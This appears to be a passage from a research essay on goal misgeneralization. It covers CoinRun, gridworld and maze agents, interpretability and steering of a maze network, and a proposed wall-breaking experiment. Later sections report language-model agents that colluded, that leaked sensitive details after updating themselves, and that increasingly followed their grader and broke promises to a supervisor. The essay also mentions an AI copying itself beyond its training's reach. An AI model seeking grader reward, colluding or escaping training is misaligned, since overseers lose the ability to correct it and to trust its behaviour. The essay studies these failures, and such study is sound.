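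If Pope is right, CoinRun is better evidence than human history that a trained system can take a wrong goal into a new setting. In CoinRun, the same network, with the same weights, trained on one kind of level and then played another. On Pope's view, no single trained system went through the human shift in this way. But CoinRun also differs from the human case because the experimenters chose the new levels, whereas humans caused their own shift.

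Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, so his story replaces natural selection with a designer, Ev. In his version, a person's learning during life corresponds to the training of an AI, and adults correspond to trained AIs, which he expects to keep learning as adults do. This answers part of Pope's objection. Ev's set of drives has lasted since ancient Africa and works like a reward function, from which every generation learns afresh.

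CoinRun is a closer model than the human case for an AI that stops learning when its developers release it. If an AI keeps learning from its own discoveries, the human case may be closer, despite Pope's objection, and a network with fixed weights offers little evidence about such an AI.

### Two games in which the agent causes the shift

Shah and colleagues built two games in which the agent's own behaviour produces the new situation. Both take place on a grid that the agent can see in full.

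The first, Monster Gridworld, starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples on a 14 by 14 grid. An apple earns 1 point. Running into a monster costs 1 point unless the agent has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The researchers trained some agents on 25-step episodes and then let them play for 200 steps. Monsters are nearly always present during the first 25 steps, so shields are useful. Later, a trained agent has often destroyed every monster, and shields are useless. The agents trained on 25 steps still kept collecting more shields, and fewer apples, than agents trained on the full 200. Agents trained on 100 steps, which had encountered boards without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

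In this test, the researchers kept the same board and let the game run longer than in training. The agent caused the shift by killing the monsters. But its weights were fixed, so it didn't gain any new ability. The researchers had also chosen the length of the training episodes, which usually ended before the monsters ran out.

Tree Gridworld adds the missing rise in skill. The agent moves around a 10 by 10 grid with up to ten trees and gets 1 point for each tree it chops down. New trees appear more often when more trees are standing. Under the researchers' formula, the chance of a new tree per step is about 29% with nine trees standing, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The best policy is to chop less when trees are scarce. The game has no episodes and no separate test. The agent plays on 256 copies of the grid at once and never stops learning.

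At first the agent moves at random and rarely chops anything, so the grids usually have all ten trees. During this stage, getting better at chopping always increases its reward, and its experience fits "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" equally well. As the agent improves, its reward climbs to a peak. But it keeps chopping even when only one to three trees remain, so most of the grids lose all their trees and the agent gets almost no reward for a long time. It then learns to leave the last few trees alone, and the trees recover. By the end it rarely chops unless at least seven trees are standing, and the grids usually have between six and nine. The published plots show one randomly chosen run, but the same thing happened with other random seeds.

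The tree example is much closer to the human case than CoinRun is, because the agent's rising skill caused the scarcity. The researchers wrote the rule that makes trees grow back slowly, but they didn't have to separate the two goals themselves.

One sceptical commenter thought the agent deserved credit for learning to manage the trees after only one failure. This is fair, since the reward was correct and eventually repaired the agent's behaviour. But the researchers also tried a version in which trees never come back once they are all gone. The agent still chopped down every tree, and could never recover. Shah's team gives a more worrying example of a mistake that can't be corrected, in which an AI copies itself to a server where training can't reach it.

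It is less clear that the agent had a wrong goal. Chopping the last tree could be poor foresight, which would make this a capability failure. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it counts as goal misgeneralization only if a little extra tuning could have taught the agent to chop sustainably. The agent's slow recovery doesn't settle that question, because an agent with no trees has almost nothing to learn from.

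### An agent that followed a misleading partner

The researchers designed both of these games to produce the failure, but Shah and colleagues found the sphere-visiting agent's failure "in the wild", when it followed a bot along a wrong route. Another team had trained the agent, MEDAL-ADR, to learn by watching others, and had already suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would be less inclined to follow bad ones.

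The agent's world is 32 metres square and contains five spheres. In training, the expert bot sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent had to remember the route. The agent got no reward for following the expert, but it was also trained to predict the expert's position, which may have made following easier to learn.

In the test, the partner stayed for the whole episode. The researchers paired the agent with the misleading bot, the expert, and a bot that moved at random, using 100 random seeds for each pairing.

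The agent follows even the misleading bot, which is good evidence that a wrong goal can arise when nobody has arranged the training to produce one. But experimenters still designed the shift, by programming a bot that is wrong at every step. The test therefore doesn't show how often an agent like this would meet a bad guide if nobody supplied one.

One of the researchers recalled that the other examples took varying amounts of work. The arithmetic test in which Gopher output "What's 6?" worked immediately, but Monster Gridworld needed quite a lot of adjustment. At first the agents ran away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the team made the monsters faster. In other versions the agents moved somewhat randomly, possibly because the apples and shields were so densely packed that planning a route helped little.

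Tree Gridworld was originally planned as a never-ending version of the monster game. The agents typically failed even to learn to collect shields, and the team spent a long time trying to fix this before removing the shields. They then got the simpler game working fairly quickly.

Much of this tuning was meant to get agents to play well at all, and the eventual failures are still real. But agents could already play competently by running away from the monsters, and the team sped the monsters up so that agents would depend on shields, the proxy it had in mind. An agent trained on the original version might not have pursued shields once the monsters were gone.

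### Agents that update themselves

More recent experiments test agents that change themselves as they work. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents acting as personal assistants to a fictional user. The agents' weights were fixed, but each agent could rewrite one part of its setup: its instructions, its memory procedures, or its tools. The agents first did ordinary tasks that encouraged such updates. The researchers then turned updating off and gave the agents new tasks that they could complete safely. They gave the same new tasks to an otherwise identical agent that had never updated itself.

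Updating made the agents more capable. They completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the agents that hadn't updated. They also failed 316 of the 720 safety tests, while the others failed none. One agent wrote itself a tool that left sensitive details visible unless someone specifically asked to hide them.

The zero is misleading by itself, because a search program kept rewriting the test tasks to find ones where the updated agent failed and the other didn't. Across all the versions the program tried, the updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the others failed 833 (24%). The search was designed to find such gaps, so neither set of figures estimates how often ordinary users would see these failures. Das and colleagues compare the search to red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail.

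Still, the experiment differs from CoinRun in that the same process of self-updating made the agents more capable and less safe. The comparison with agents that didn't update also preserves much of CoinRun's causal clarity. But the agents changed themselves more than they changed the world, and the researchers' program still chose the later tasks. The failures are also less like the pursuit of a rival goal. An assistant that reveals too much, for example, has usually applied a habit from one task to another where it does harm.

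Agents can also change one another's situation. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes a group of agents, several of which were cautious at first but began colluding after seeing the group succeed in the first round. By the third round, every agent was colluding. The paper argues that even an agent that is perfectly aligned at release may not stay aligned as it adapts.

### When the cause of a shift matters

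The cause of the shift makes no difference to the CoinRun agent, because it responds only to what is on the screen. If it could somehow move a coin to the middle of the level, it would run past that coin just as it runs past one that a researcher has moved. For an agent like this, a shift designed by researchers can stand in for one the agent causes, as long as they build the situation that the agent would have created. In Monster Gridworld, researchers could have deleted the monsters by hand and would probably have seen much the same hoarding of shields.

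A shift chosen by experimenters can't stand in for one the agent causes if the agent changes along with its situation. Suppose someone had removed seven of the ten trees from Tree Gridworld early in training. The agent would have wandered among the other three and seldom hit one, and the test would have revealed nothing wrong. The danger appears only when a skilled agent has few trees, and the agent isn't skilled yet at the time of the test. Someone who tests an AI before a large rise in capability has the same problem, however well they choose the situations.

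Experimenters also have to think of the relevant situations, or at least specify a set that contains them. The guarantee in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* covers only the levels the designers included. Ev could have tested her humans on every food in ancient Africa without learning how they would respond to ice cream. Byrnes favours testing AIs before release, but for this reason he doubts that it can give anyone high confidence in an AI that keeps inventing new options.

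A shift designed by experimenters also can't show whether an agent would have caused it. An AI with the wrong goal might never find a way to separate that goal from the intended one, or might find one and not use it. CoinRun didn't test this, because the experimenters chose where to put the coin and the agent couldn't move it.

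## Whether the agents had one goal that failed to transfer

The comparison with the sharp left turn treats an agent as having a skill and a separate goal. But an agent could have several goals and pursue different ones in different places, or it could have learned a set of reactions to the screen that only look like the pursuit of a goal. Researchers have looked for evidence in how the agents move and in what happens inside their networks.

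### When a path counts as goal-directed

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can describe a system as having beliefs and goals when this helps us predict what it does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the idea into a calculation, which Langosco and colleagues use in their definition of goal misgeneralization. It compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. A *device* simply maps inputs to outputs, while an *agent* picks outputs that serve some objective. An observed path, τ, has a probability under each explanation:

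p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d)

The first line averages over the rewards R that an agent might be optimizing, and the second over possible devices d. The weights η express how plausible each reward or device was before anyone saw the path. If "agent" and "device" start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

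Besides a low reward, goal misgeneralization requires p_agt(τ) to be larger than p_dev(τ) on average across the policy's paths in the test.

Langosco and colleagues tried this out on a 20 by 20 grid. To imitate the mouse in Maze I, they generated paths that took the shortest route from a random start to a fixed square, although the true goal was somewhere else. Each possible reward paid for reaching one particular square, and the possible devices reacted only to the kind of square in front of them. The negative logarithm of the path's probability was 14.1 for an agent and 30 for a device, and a smaller number means a more probable path. Taking these as natural logarithms, the probabilities are e^−14.1, or about 7.5 × 10⁻⁷, and e^−30, or about 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The path is therefore about 8 million times more probable for an agent, and with equal starting odds

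P(agent | τ) = 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ / (7.5 × 10⁻⁷ + 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴) ≈ 0.9999999

The published table lists 0.9999. For a system that wanders at random until it comes across a route it has memorized, the two figures are 72 and 69, and the probability that it is an agent is only about 0.07.

These numbers come from a toy grid, not from CoinRun or any trained network. The researchers wrote the rules that produced the paths, so they knew in advance which paths were goal-directed. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that sensible weights for the possible objectives are hard to choose. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes two options, weighting all objectives equally or favouring those with short descriptions.

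The result also depends on which devices the comparison includes. The devices in the grid couldn't see where they were, so they had little chance of matching a direct route across it. A CoinRun network is technically a device too, but a far more complicated one. Orseau and colleagues discuss a similar case, the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo. It only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. They treat a thermostat as a borderline case, since "start heating when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple.

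The CoinRun agent seems closer to the thermostat, because the rule "keep moving right and jump over things" is roughly as simple as the goal "try to get to the far right". The mouse in Maze I takes detours, so a goal describes its behaviour much better than a rule about directions does.

A system that is clearly an agent by this measure may not have a single goal. The formula sums over all possible goals separately for each path, so a mouse that went to the cheese in one maze and to the corner in the next would count as an agent in both. Orseau and colleagues also allow a system to change its goal partway through a path, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, and can still classify it as an agent if the changes are rare. Langosco and colleagues left this option out.

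A later measure, from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), scores each goal separately. In one example, a mouse has to go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction that a cheese goal allows is an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. The average log-probability of that prediction is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19, while a mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. During the training for Maze I, a cheese goal and a corner goal would have had the same score.

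### Two outputs that disagree in CoinRun

The CoinRun network has one output, the critic, that predicts reward and another, the actor, that picks the moves. Langosco and colleagues tested what each one responded to.

The critic was tested on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

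To study the actor, Langosco and colleagues used the levels where the agent could run through the end wall, which it did all 114 times it got there. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had usually been during training. An actor that shared the critic's apparent goal would have stopped there or come back after passing through. The researchers conclude that the actor had learned "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

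So even in CoinRun, the network as a whole does not have one wrong goal. However, jbkjr and Langosco point out that the agent doesn't use the critic's estimate directly to choose its moves. The estimate is also a prediction of reward, so the critic may be better described as wrongly predicting reward at the wall than as having its own goal. The agent's behaviour at the wall still fits one simple proxy, moving right.

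jbkjr and Langosco also looked inside the CoinRun agent that Jacob Hilton's group had published, using that group's own tools. On ordinary levels, the coin appeared to raise the critic's estimate, and one of the features that the tools picked out seemed to detect coins. On levels with a moved coin, it generally no longer raised the estimate, and coins turned up in several features, some of them mixed with saws or coloured ground. The researchers called these results "somewhat inconclusive".

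Hilton's comments on the post suggest reasons for caution. The team used the altered levels both to choose the most important features and to measure how much each one affected the critic. A coin feature with a weaker effect might have missed the list. Choosing the features on ordinary levels would have tested this. The tools also illustrate a feature with its most extreme examples, so coins can appear in most of the pictures even if the feature depends on them only slightly. Hilton's group had a feature whose pictures all contained saws, though it often responded to platforms without saws.

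Hilton also pointed out that if the coin did affect the critic less on the altered levels, the lower part of the network might have responded to the coin less, or the upper part might have given that response less weight. He thought it was probably a mixture. The difference matters for the comparison with the sharp left turn, because failing to recognize a coin in an odd place is a failure of capability, while recognizing it and giving it no weight is closer to having the wrong goal. The experiments didn't separate the two.

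### A mouse that usually reached the cheese

Researchers have learned much more about the inside of a maze network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese placed randomly within the top-right 5 by 5 squares. The Maze I agent was a different network, trained with the cheese always in the corner itself. The 5 by 5 network usually pursued cheese outside the top-right area, while networks trained with the cheese only in the corner square or in a 2 by 2 region did not.

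Mini and colleagues ran this mouse through 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the mouse had to choose between diverging routes to the cheese and the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these. If each maze counts as one choice between two routes, a cheese goal would score only about 0.09 out of 0.69 for this mouse on MacDermott and colleagues' proposed measure. The cheese goal does influence what the mouse does, but it predicts the mouse's behavior only weakly by itself.

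A statistical model correctly predicted whether the mouse would get the cheese 82.4% of the time using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The larger each distance was, the less likely the mouse was to get the cheese.

The last of these is odd, because a mouse that only wanted to get the cheese quickly would care about the number of steps to it, not the straight-line distance through the walls. The team concluded that seeing the cheese close by helps trigger pursuit. The evidence is fairly thin, since leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the model's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 6.5 points for leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner.

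*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), the team's earlier blog post, shows how much the corner matters. In one maze the mouse goes four squares out of its way for the cheese, but in another, where the cheese is farther from the corner, it won't go even two. The team had expected to find two goals, getting the cheese and going to the top right, and at first dismissed other behaviour as exceptions. They later decided that the mouse's goals were richer than that. In some mazes, for instance, it goes to neither the cheese nor the top right.

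### Channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the screen. These 32,768 numbers are activations, which the network recomputes for every screen, unlike its fixed weights. Mini and colleagues looked at the grids and found eleven channels that showed where the cheese was.

To check that these channels carried the cheese's location, they replaced the activations in them with ones recorded in a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore seem to affect the mouse mainly by carrying the cheese's location, though the 11% suggests they also carry something else.

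Another version of the test gave a less striking result. Across all the open squares in 30 mazes, the replacement changed the move probabilities by an average of 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and 1.26% when it could be anywhere. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. Turner and colleagues say this result was a bit weaker than they would expect if the eleven channels being tested carried only the cheese's location. They also think averaging may hide large changes at a few important squares.

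When the team set a single activation in a cheese-tracking channel to a high value, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze matching that activation's position. This worked best for places near the route to the top right. One member of the team estimated off the cuff that editing about eleven activations would send the mouse to the top-left corner half the time and to the bottom-right corner 14% of the time. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than any of the edits, so other parts of the network probably track it too.

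They also recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the difference from its activations as the mouse moved. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the top right. Adding the difference had no effect on how often the mouse chose the cheese. They derived a second set of numbers from a change to the top-right part of a maze, and adding it drew the mouse towards the corner. The two edits could work at the same time, which is some evidence that the cheese and the corner influence the mouse separately.

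### A belief about the cheese or a desire for it

Turner and colleagues described one of these channels as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter asked why it wasn't the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, since that belief should change when the cheese moves. If the edit gave the mouse a false belief about the cheese's location but left its desire for cheese unchanged, the mouse would also go to the wrong place.

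One reply was that several channels record the cheese's location, but each seems to start a slightly different computation, which encourages the mouse to go there under slightly different conditions. Another was that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation. On this view, the motivation to seek cheese is just whatever part of the network draws the mouse towards it, so you change that motivation when you change where the mouse "thinks" the cheese is.

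The commenter agreed that motivation has to reduce to something simpler, but doubted that editing beliefs would give anyone reliable control over a much smarter agent that made complicated plans. They would reserve the word "values" for parts of an agent that allowed such control. The team member accepted the point about control and said the main aim was to understand how learned motivations are structured.

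The commenter's objection seems right about what the edits show. Subtracting the cheese activations often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze, so it may have stopped the network from detecting cheese at that spot. The effects differed in a few mazes, so this isn't the whole explanation. The edit that drew the mouse to the corner has a similar problem. The team made it by comparing a maze with a version in which the mouse could get farther into the top right, so the edit might encode where the corner is rather than how strongly the mouse is drawn there.

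### Several goals, one goal or none

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. This fits *shard theory*, which some of them favour. The theory holds that training gives an agent many small motivations, or shards, that become active in different contexts.

One commenter on the post cited the 5 by 5 network as evidence against the idea that training selects a goal that earns the maximum reward, with other factors only breaking ties. Going to the top-right region was not enough to earn this mouse the maximum reward, because it still had to find the cheese once it got there. This is a good argument against treating "go to the corner" as a complete alternative to the intended goal. But a two-part rule, "head for the top right, and turn aside for cheese that is close", would have done very well in training and roughly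 matches what the mouse does. The training data could still have been ambiguous between the intended goal and a rule like this.

If the mouse does have several goals, it is misleading to say that its alignment failed to generalize, because the intended goal was one of them and the mouse usually pursued it when it had to choose. The mouse also resembles the loose collection of rules of thumb in the replacement account of the sharp left turn. On that account, it hasn't yet gone through the turn, and its behaviour gives little indication of which goals a coherent successor would have.

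Another possibility is that the mouse has one goal, the cheese, but is bad at working out which way the cheese is. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* has some evidence for this. It describes channel 121, near the end of the same network, which pushes the mouse to go up when the channel's activations are high. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the training region, the mouse at a fork and the channel strongly active, going up led to the cheese 99.5% of the time. With the cheese elsewhere, going up led to it only 39% of the time and otherwise led to the corner, but the mouse still went up in 95% of these mazes.

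The researcher then put the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares and set the channel to zero. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, compared with 40% before. The later layers had apparently learned to rely on the channel's signal to find the cheese, but outside the training region the signal often pointed to the corner.

If that is the right description, the intended goal did transfer and a capability failed, which is the reverse of the pattern in the sharp left turn. But the eleven channels halfway through the network tracked the cheese even when it was far from the corner, so something went wrong between those channels and the choice of a move. This could be described as a mistake about where the cheese is or as a pull towards the corner, and the numbers for channel 121 fit both. The researcher's "wild guess" was that the mouse first learned to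 go to the corner, then began to learn to go to the cheese, and that training stopped before the old goal had completely gone.

The same evidence also fits an account in which the mouse has no goals. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* suggests that many components each push the network towards a particular move, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and that the last layers add up these pushes. A commenter on the post said this is basically how shard theory describes an agent. So the disagreement over whether the mouse has several goals or only a collection of reactions is partly about words.

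Whether the agents had a goal matters for Soares's argument that an AI's objective is a free parameter. If a network has only reactions, its skill at reaching the corner and its "goal" of reaching the corner are the same set of reactions, so it makes little sense to say that one transferred and the other didn't. The failure would still count as goal misgeneralization under the behavioural definitions, and could still do harm in a more powerful system.

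The editing experiments are the best evidence against the strictest version of this view. When the team changed one activation, the mouse often used its usual maze-solving skill to reach a place it would not otherwise have gone. This suggests that the network's navigation is at least partly separate from its choice of target.

A more recent experiment with Heist, the game that Keys and Chests came from, points to the same conclusion. A researcher trained a small network to collect up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red) and then reach a gem. In a maze without locks, where the agent could have gone straight to the gem, it still went for the blue key first 93% of the time. When the researcher added the same number to every activation in one layer, the agent went for the green key first in up to 94% of trials and still navigated competently. The same method in that layer got it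 to go for the red key first in at most 52% of trials.

The Heist network used the same channels for all four targets, and the channels' activity level depended on the target. Since this network had several targets without a separate part for each, failing to find separate parts in another network wouldn't show that it had only one goal. However, the experiment involved a single small network, and the edits pushed it into states it would not normally be in.

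The 5 by 5 mouse is thus a poor example of one goal failing to transfer. CoinRun and Maze I are better examples, at least judging by behaviour, because a single proxy accounts for most of what the agent did in each game. In CoinRun that proxy may be little more than a habit of moving right, so Maze I is the stronger example of an agent that kept its skill but had the wrong goal. But Maze I also has the least evidence about what happened inside the network.

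## What experiment in these environments would come closer

A maze experiment could include the rise in capability that CoinRun and Maze I lacked. The agent would have to pass tests of its goal and then gain an ability that takes it into situations the tests didn't cover. The design below is an untested proposal, but it adapts games and measurements that maze researchers already use.

### A mouse that learns to break walls

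*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* includes a dish game, in which a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies on a dish. This game is a good starting point because researchers already know it can produce a proxy goal.

The mouse would first train on mazes where the cheese always lies on a dish, but the dish can be anywhere. Training would continue until the mouse reaches the cheese by a nearly shortest route in almost all held-out mazes. A mouse that went to a corner would fail this test, so success would show that varying the location had worked, but not whether the mouse is after the cheese or the dish.

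Next, the mouse would gain an action that breaks the wall in front of it. It would still get a reward only for reaching the cheese, and a smaller one the longer it takes. If each step after the first multiplies the reward by 0.98, a 20-step route earns about 0.68 and a 10-step shortcut earns about 0.83, so the mouse has a reason to learn to break walls. The cheese would still always be on the dish, so this training would give no new evidence about whether the cheese or the dish is the goal.

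Each test maze would also contain a hidden room, which looks like solid wall until something opens it. Off to one side of the room is an empty dish. Breaking in also opens a door on the far side, which leads to the cheese. A mouse that breaks through to take a shortcut would therefore come across a dish without cheese for the first time. (The mazes used to teach wall-breaking should contain hidden rooms too, but empty ones, so that only the dish is new.)

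The researchers would still build the room and put the dish in it, but they wouldn't decide when the mouse encounters the dish, and a mouse that can't break walls would never encounter it. This is closer to a self-generated shift than moving the coin in CoinRun is.

### Four conditions

If the mouse went to the empty dish, the cause could be the unfamiliar situation or something that changed in the mouse as it learned to break walls. Separating the two takes four conditions:

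| | The room is empty | The room contains an empty dish |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse can't break walls, so the researchers open the room | A: no new ability, no shift | B: shift only |
| The mouse can break walls and opens the room itself | C: new ability only | D: new ability and shift |

The mice in A and B should get the same amount of extra training as the others, but with a wall-breaking action that does nothing. Otherwise the comparison would mix up the effect of the new ability with the effect of extra practice. The mice in A and B should also start their tests in the same mazes and on the same squares where the other mice broke in.

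In each condition, the researchers would record how often the mouse steps on the dish's square before it reaches the cheese. They need the empty rooms because some mice will step there by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured such accidents by putting an invisible object in their mazes. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object in 80% of tests as a full preference for it.

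If A, B, C and D stand for these rates, the effect of the ability beyond that of the shift is

(D − C) − (B − A)

Suppose the mice step on the square 10% of the time when the room is empty, whether or not they can break walls, and mice that can't break walls go to the dish 60% of the time. If mice that can break walls also go to it 60% of the time, the effect is zero. If they go to it 85% of the time, the effect is (85 − 10) − (60 − 10) = 25 percentage points, which would suggest that learning to break walls had changed what the mice pursue.

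The ability could still cause harm even if the effect were zero. If the mice broke into the room in 40% of mazes and then went to the dish 60% of the time, they would go to an empty dish in 24% of all mazes. Mice without the ability would never do so unless someone opened the room for them. An effect of zero would fit the account of the sharp left turn in which an AI keeps its old goal and finds new ways to pursue it, while a clearly positive effect would fit better with the account in which further training replaces the goal.

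The researchers should repeat all of these tests at many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training, without letting the copies learn from the tests. They could measure skill by the share of mazes the mouse finishes and by how the length of its route compares with that of the shortest one. Average episode length, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek used, is a rougher measure. As they point out, an agent that plays perfectly in more than half of the mazes and gets stuck in the rest could have an average of 200 steps and a median of 4.

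The experiment would also need many random seeds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the seed, and exactly one was highly capable but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one agent in 512 is like this, a batch of 100 has only about an 18% chance of containing one. Large batches are still practical in small mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified version cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes.

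### What the three interpretations predict

People who see CoinRun as a small version of the sharp left turn should expect the mouse to break walls skilfully in new mazes and use the openings to reach empty dishes. They don't have to expect this ability to add to the effect of the shift, because on their view the goal was never secure. They should be surprised if mice that can break walls nearly always went past the dish to the cheese, at least if mice without the ability went to the dish.

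The objection that the game experiments involve no rise in capability is mostly about which results are relevant, so it doesn't predict how a new experiment would turn out. If mice went to the dish only when researchers opened the room, that would repeat the CoinRun result, but what happens when mice open the room themselves would be new evidence, whatever the outcome.

If the games show an ordinary ambiguity in the training data, the mouse should seek the dish at the same rate with and without the ability to break walls. Training on a few mazes with the cheese off the dish should also fix the problem permanently. A fix that worked until the mouse learned to break walls and then failed would be evidence against this explanation.

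### Testing whether a fix survives

That last possibility is a version of Pope's proposed test of whether an alignment technique still works after a capability advance. In the maze, the technique is adding mazes with the cheese off the dish, and the advance is wall-breaking. The researchers would train some mice with the fix and some without, test both groups on mazes that separate the cheese from the dish, teach both groups to break walls, and test them again. Then

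interference = benefit of the fix before the advance − benefit after it

where the benefit is the difference between the two groups in how often they choose the cheese. If the fix raised that rate from 40% to 95% before wall-breaking but only from 40% to 70% afterwards, the benefit would have fallen from 55 points to 30, and the interference would be 25 points. The group without the fix matters because wall-breaking might make all the mice worse at choosing the cheese, for reasons unrelated to the fix.

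Pope's test doesn't need an advance as dramatic as a new ability, and he wrote that researchers could start on it immediately. Choosing the pairs at random, as he suggested, is a good way to measure how much interference is typical. It is less suited to finding a sharp left turn, since a single advance that defeated most techniques would be enough for one, and a random sample could easily miss that advance. Pope also thinks that if AI progress becomes very fast, the cause will probably be AIs contributing to AI research or seeking out their own training data. He expects researchers to be able to experiment on both beforehand. Giving a maze agent one new action doesn't closely resemble either.

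### Why a null result would settle little

If the mice kept going to the cheese after learning to break walls, and mice without that ability also ignored the dish when researchers opened the room, then training had probably given them the right goal. The experiment would have had no hidden proxy to expose, and researchers would have to try again with a different proxy.

A null result would be more informative if mice without the ability often went to the dish and mice with it went no more often. Even then, the result would cover only one ability in one small network. Soares expects growing capability to undermine alignment because a better planner finds more ways to achieve its goals, including ways around its designers. A feedforward network that responds to one screen at a time can learn to break a wall when that shortens its route, but it can't work out other uses for breaking walls. The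 process Soares worries about could therefore occur in a system that plans even if it doesn't occur in the mouse.

The number of agents also limits what a null result can show. If none of 100 independently trained agents changed its goal, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (at the usual 95% confidence level). A positive result would show that a new ability can change a small agent's goal, but not that this is likely in a general-purpose AI.

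### How goals change during training in existing maze studies

One group has already tracked an agent's behaviour through training in a simplified cheese game. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, used an open 11 by 11 grid with no inner walls. In their main example, they placed the cheese at random in 60% of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. The agent went through three stages:

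1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top-left corner, but took a route through the cheese if there was one on the way.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

The agent's behaviour stayed roughly the same for long periods and then changed quite abruptly. If training had stopped in the second stage, its behaviour would have looked like goal misgeneralization.

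The researchers explain this as a trade-off between performance and simplicity. They study an idealized learner that, after n episodes, prefers whichever policy has the lower value of

n × G + λ × log n

Here G is the policy's average regret, and λ measures its complexity, based on how precisely the network's weights must be set to produce it. A simple policy with more regret beats a complex one with less as long as

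difference in λ > (n / log n) × difference in G

The right-hand side grows with n, and the learner eventually switches to the better policy. In the experiments, estimated complexity did rise as regret fell, averaging about 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages across 25 runs. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out exactly how this learner relates to ordinary training.

The formula helps explain when more training can correct a goal. In standard CoinRun, running right loses no reward as long as the coin is at the end. The difference in G is then about zero, so if running right is the simpler policy, the idealized learner will prefer it however long it trains. The same is true of a mouse that pursues the dish in the proposed experiment. In the grid, going to the corner lost reward whenever the cheese was somewhere else, so more training could correct that goal.

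In this study, the agent's goal improved along with its skill, which is the opposite of a sharp left turn. But Elliott and colleagues tracked performance on the same mix of levels the agent trained on, and those levels rewarded the improvement. They didn't give the agent a new ability or test whether its goal would survive gaining one.

Other maze results, such as the benefit of placing the cheese in a larger region, mostly concern the variety of training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports that ordinary training became slightly more robust in the dish game when run for much longer. Neither result separates the effect of greater capability from the effect of more evidence about the goal. Network size could also matter, but Elliott and colleagues used a single network design, so their results don't show whether a larger network would have stopped heading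 for the corner sooner.

### Language models at different stages of training

Unlike the mazes, language models offer a series of increasingly capable versions of one general system. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The paper begins with the CoinRun example, but its proxy is the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. A model that does what its grader rewards behaves identically to one that does what its developers want whenever those are the same.

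To separate the two, the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained two copies of it, each on a different set of invented documents, such as fake news articles and academic papers. In one set, the grader rewards a certain coding style and the developers prefer the opposite. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The difference in how often the two copies use that style shows how much the model follows the grader. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader likes would have been less reliable, because a capable model might suspect a test.

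Later versions followed the grader more, on average, across 14 coding evaluations. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little, so they weren't just becoming more responsive to the documents in general.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives a more worrying example. The model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then can't finish its task without it. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

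It is unclear how general this trend is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that the effect did not replicate when using the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

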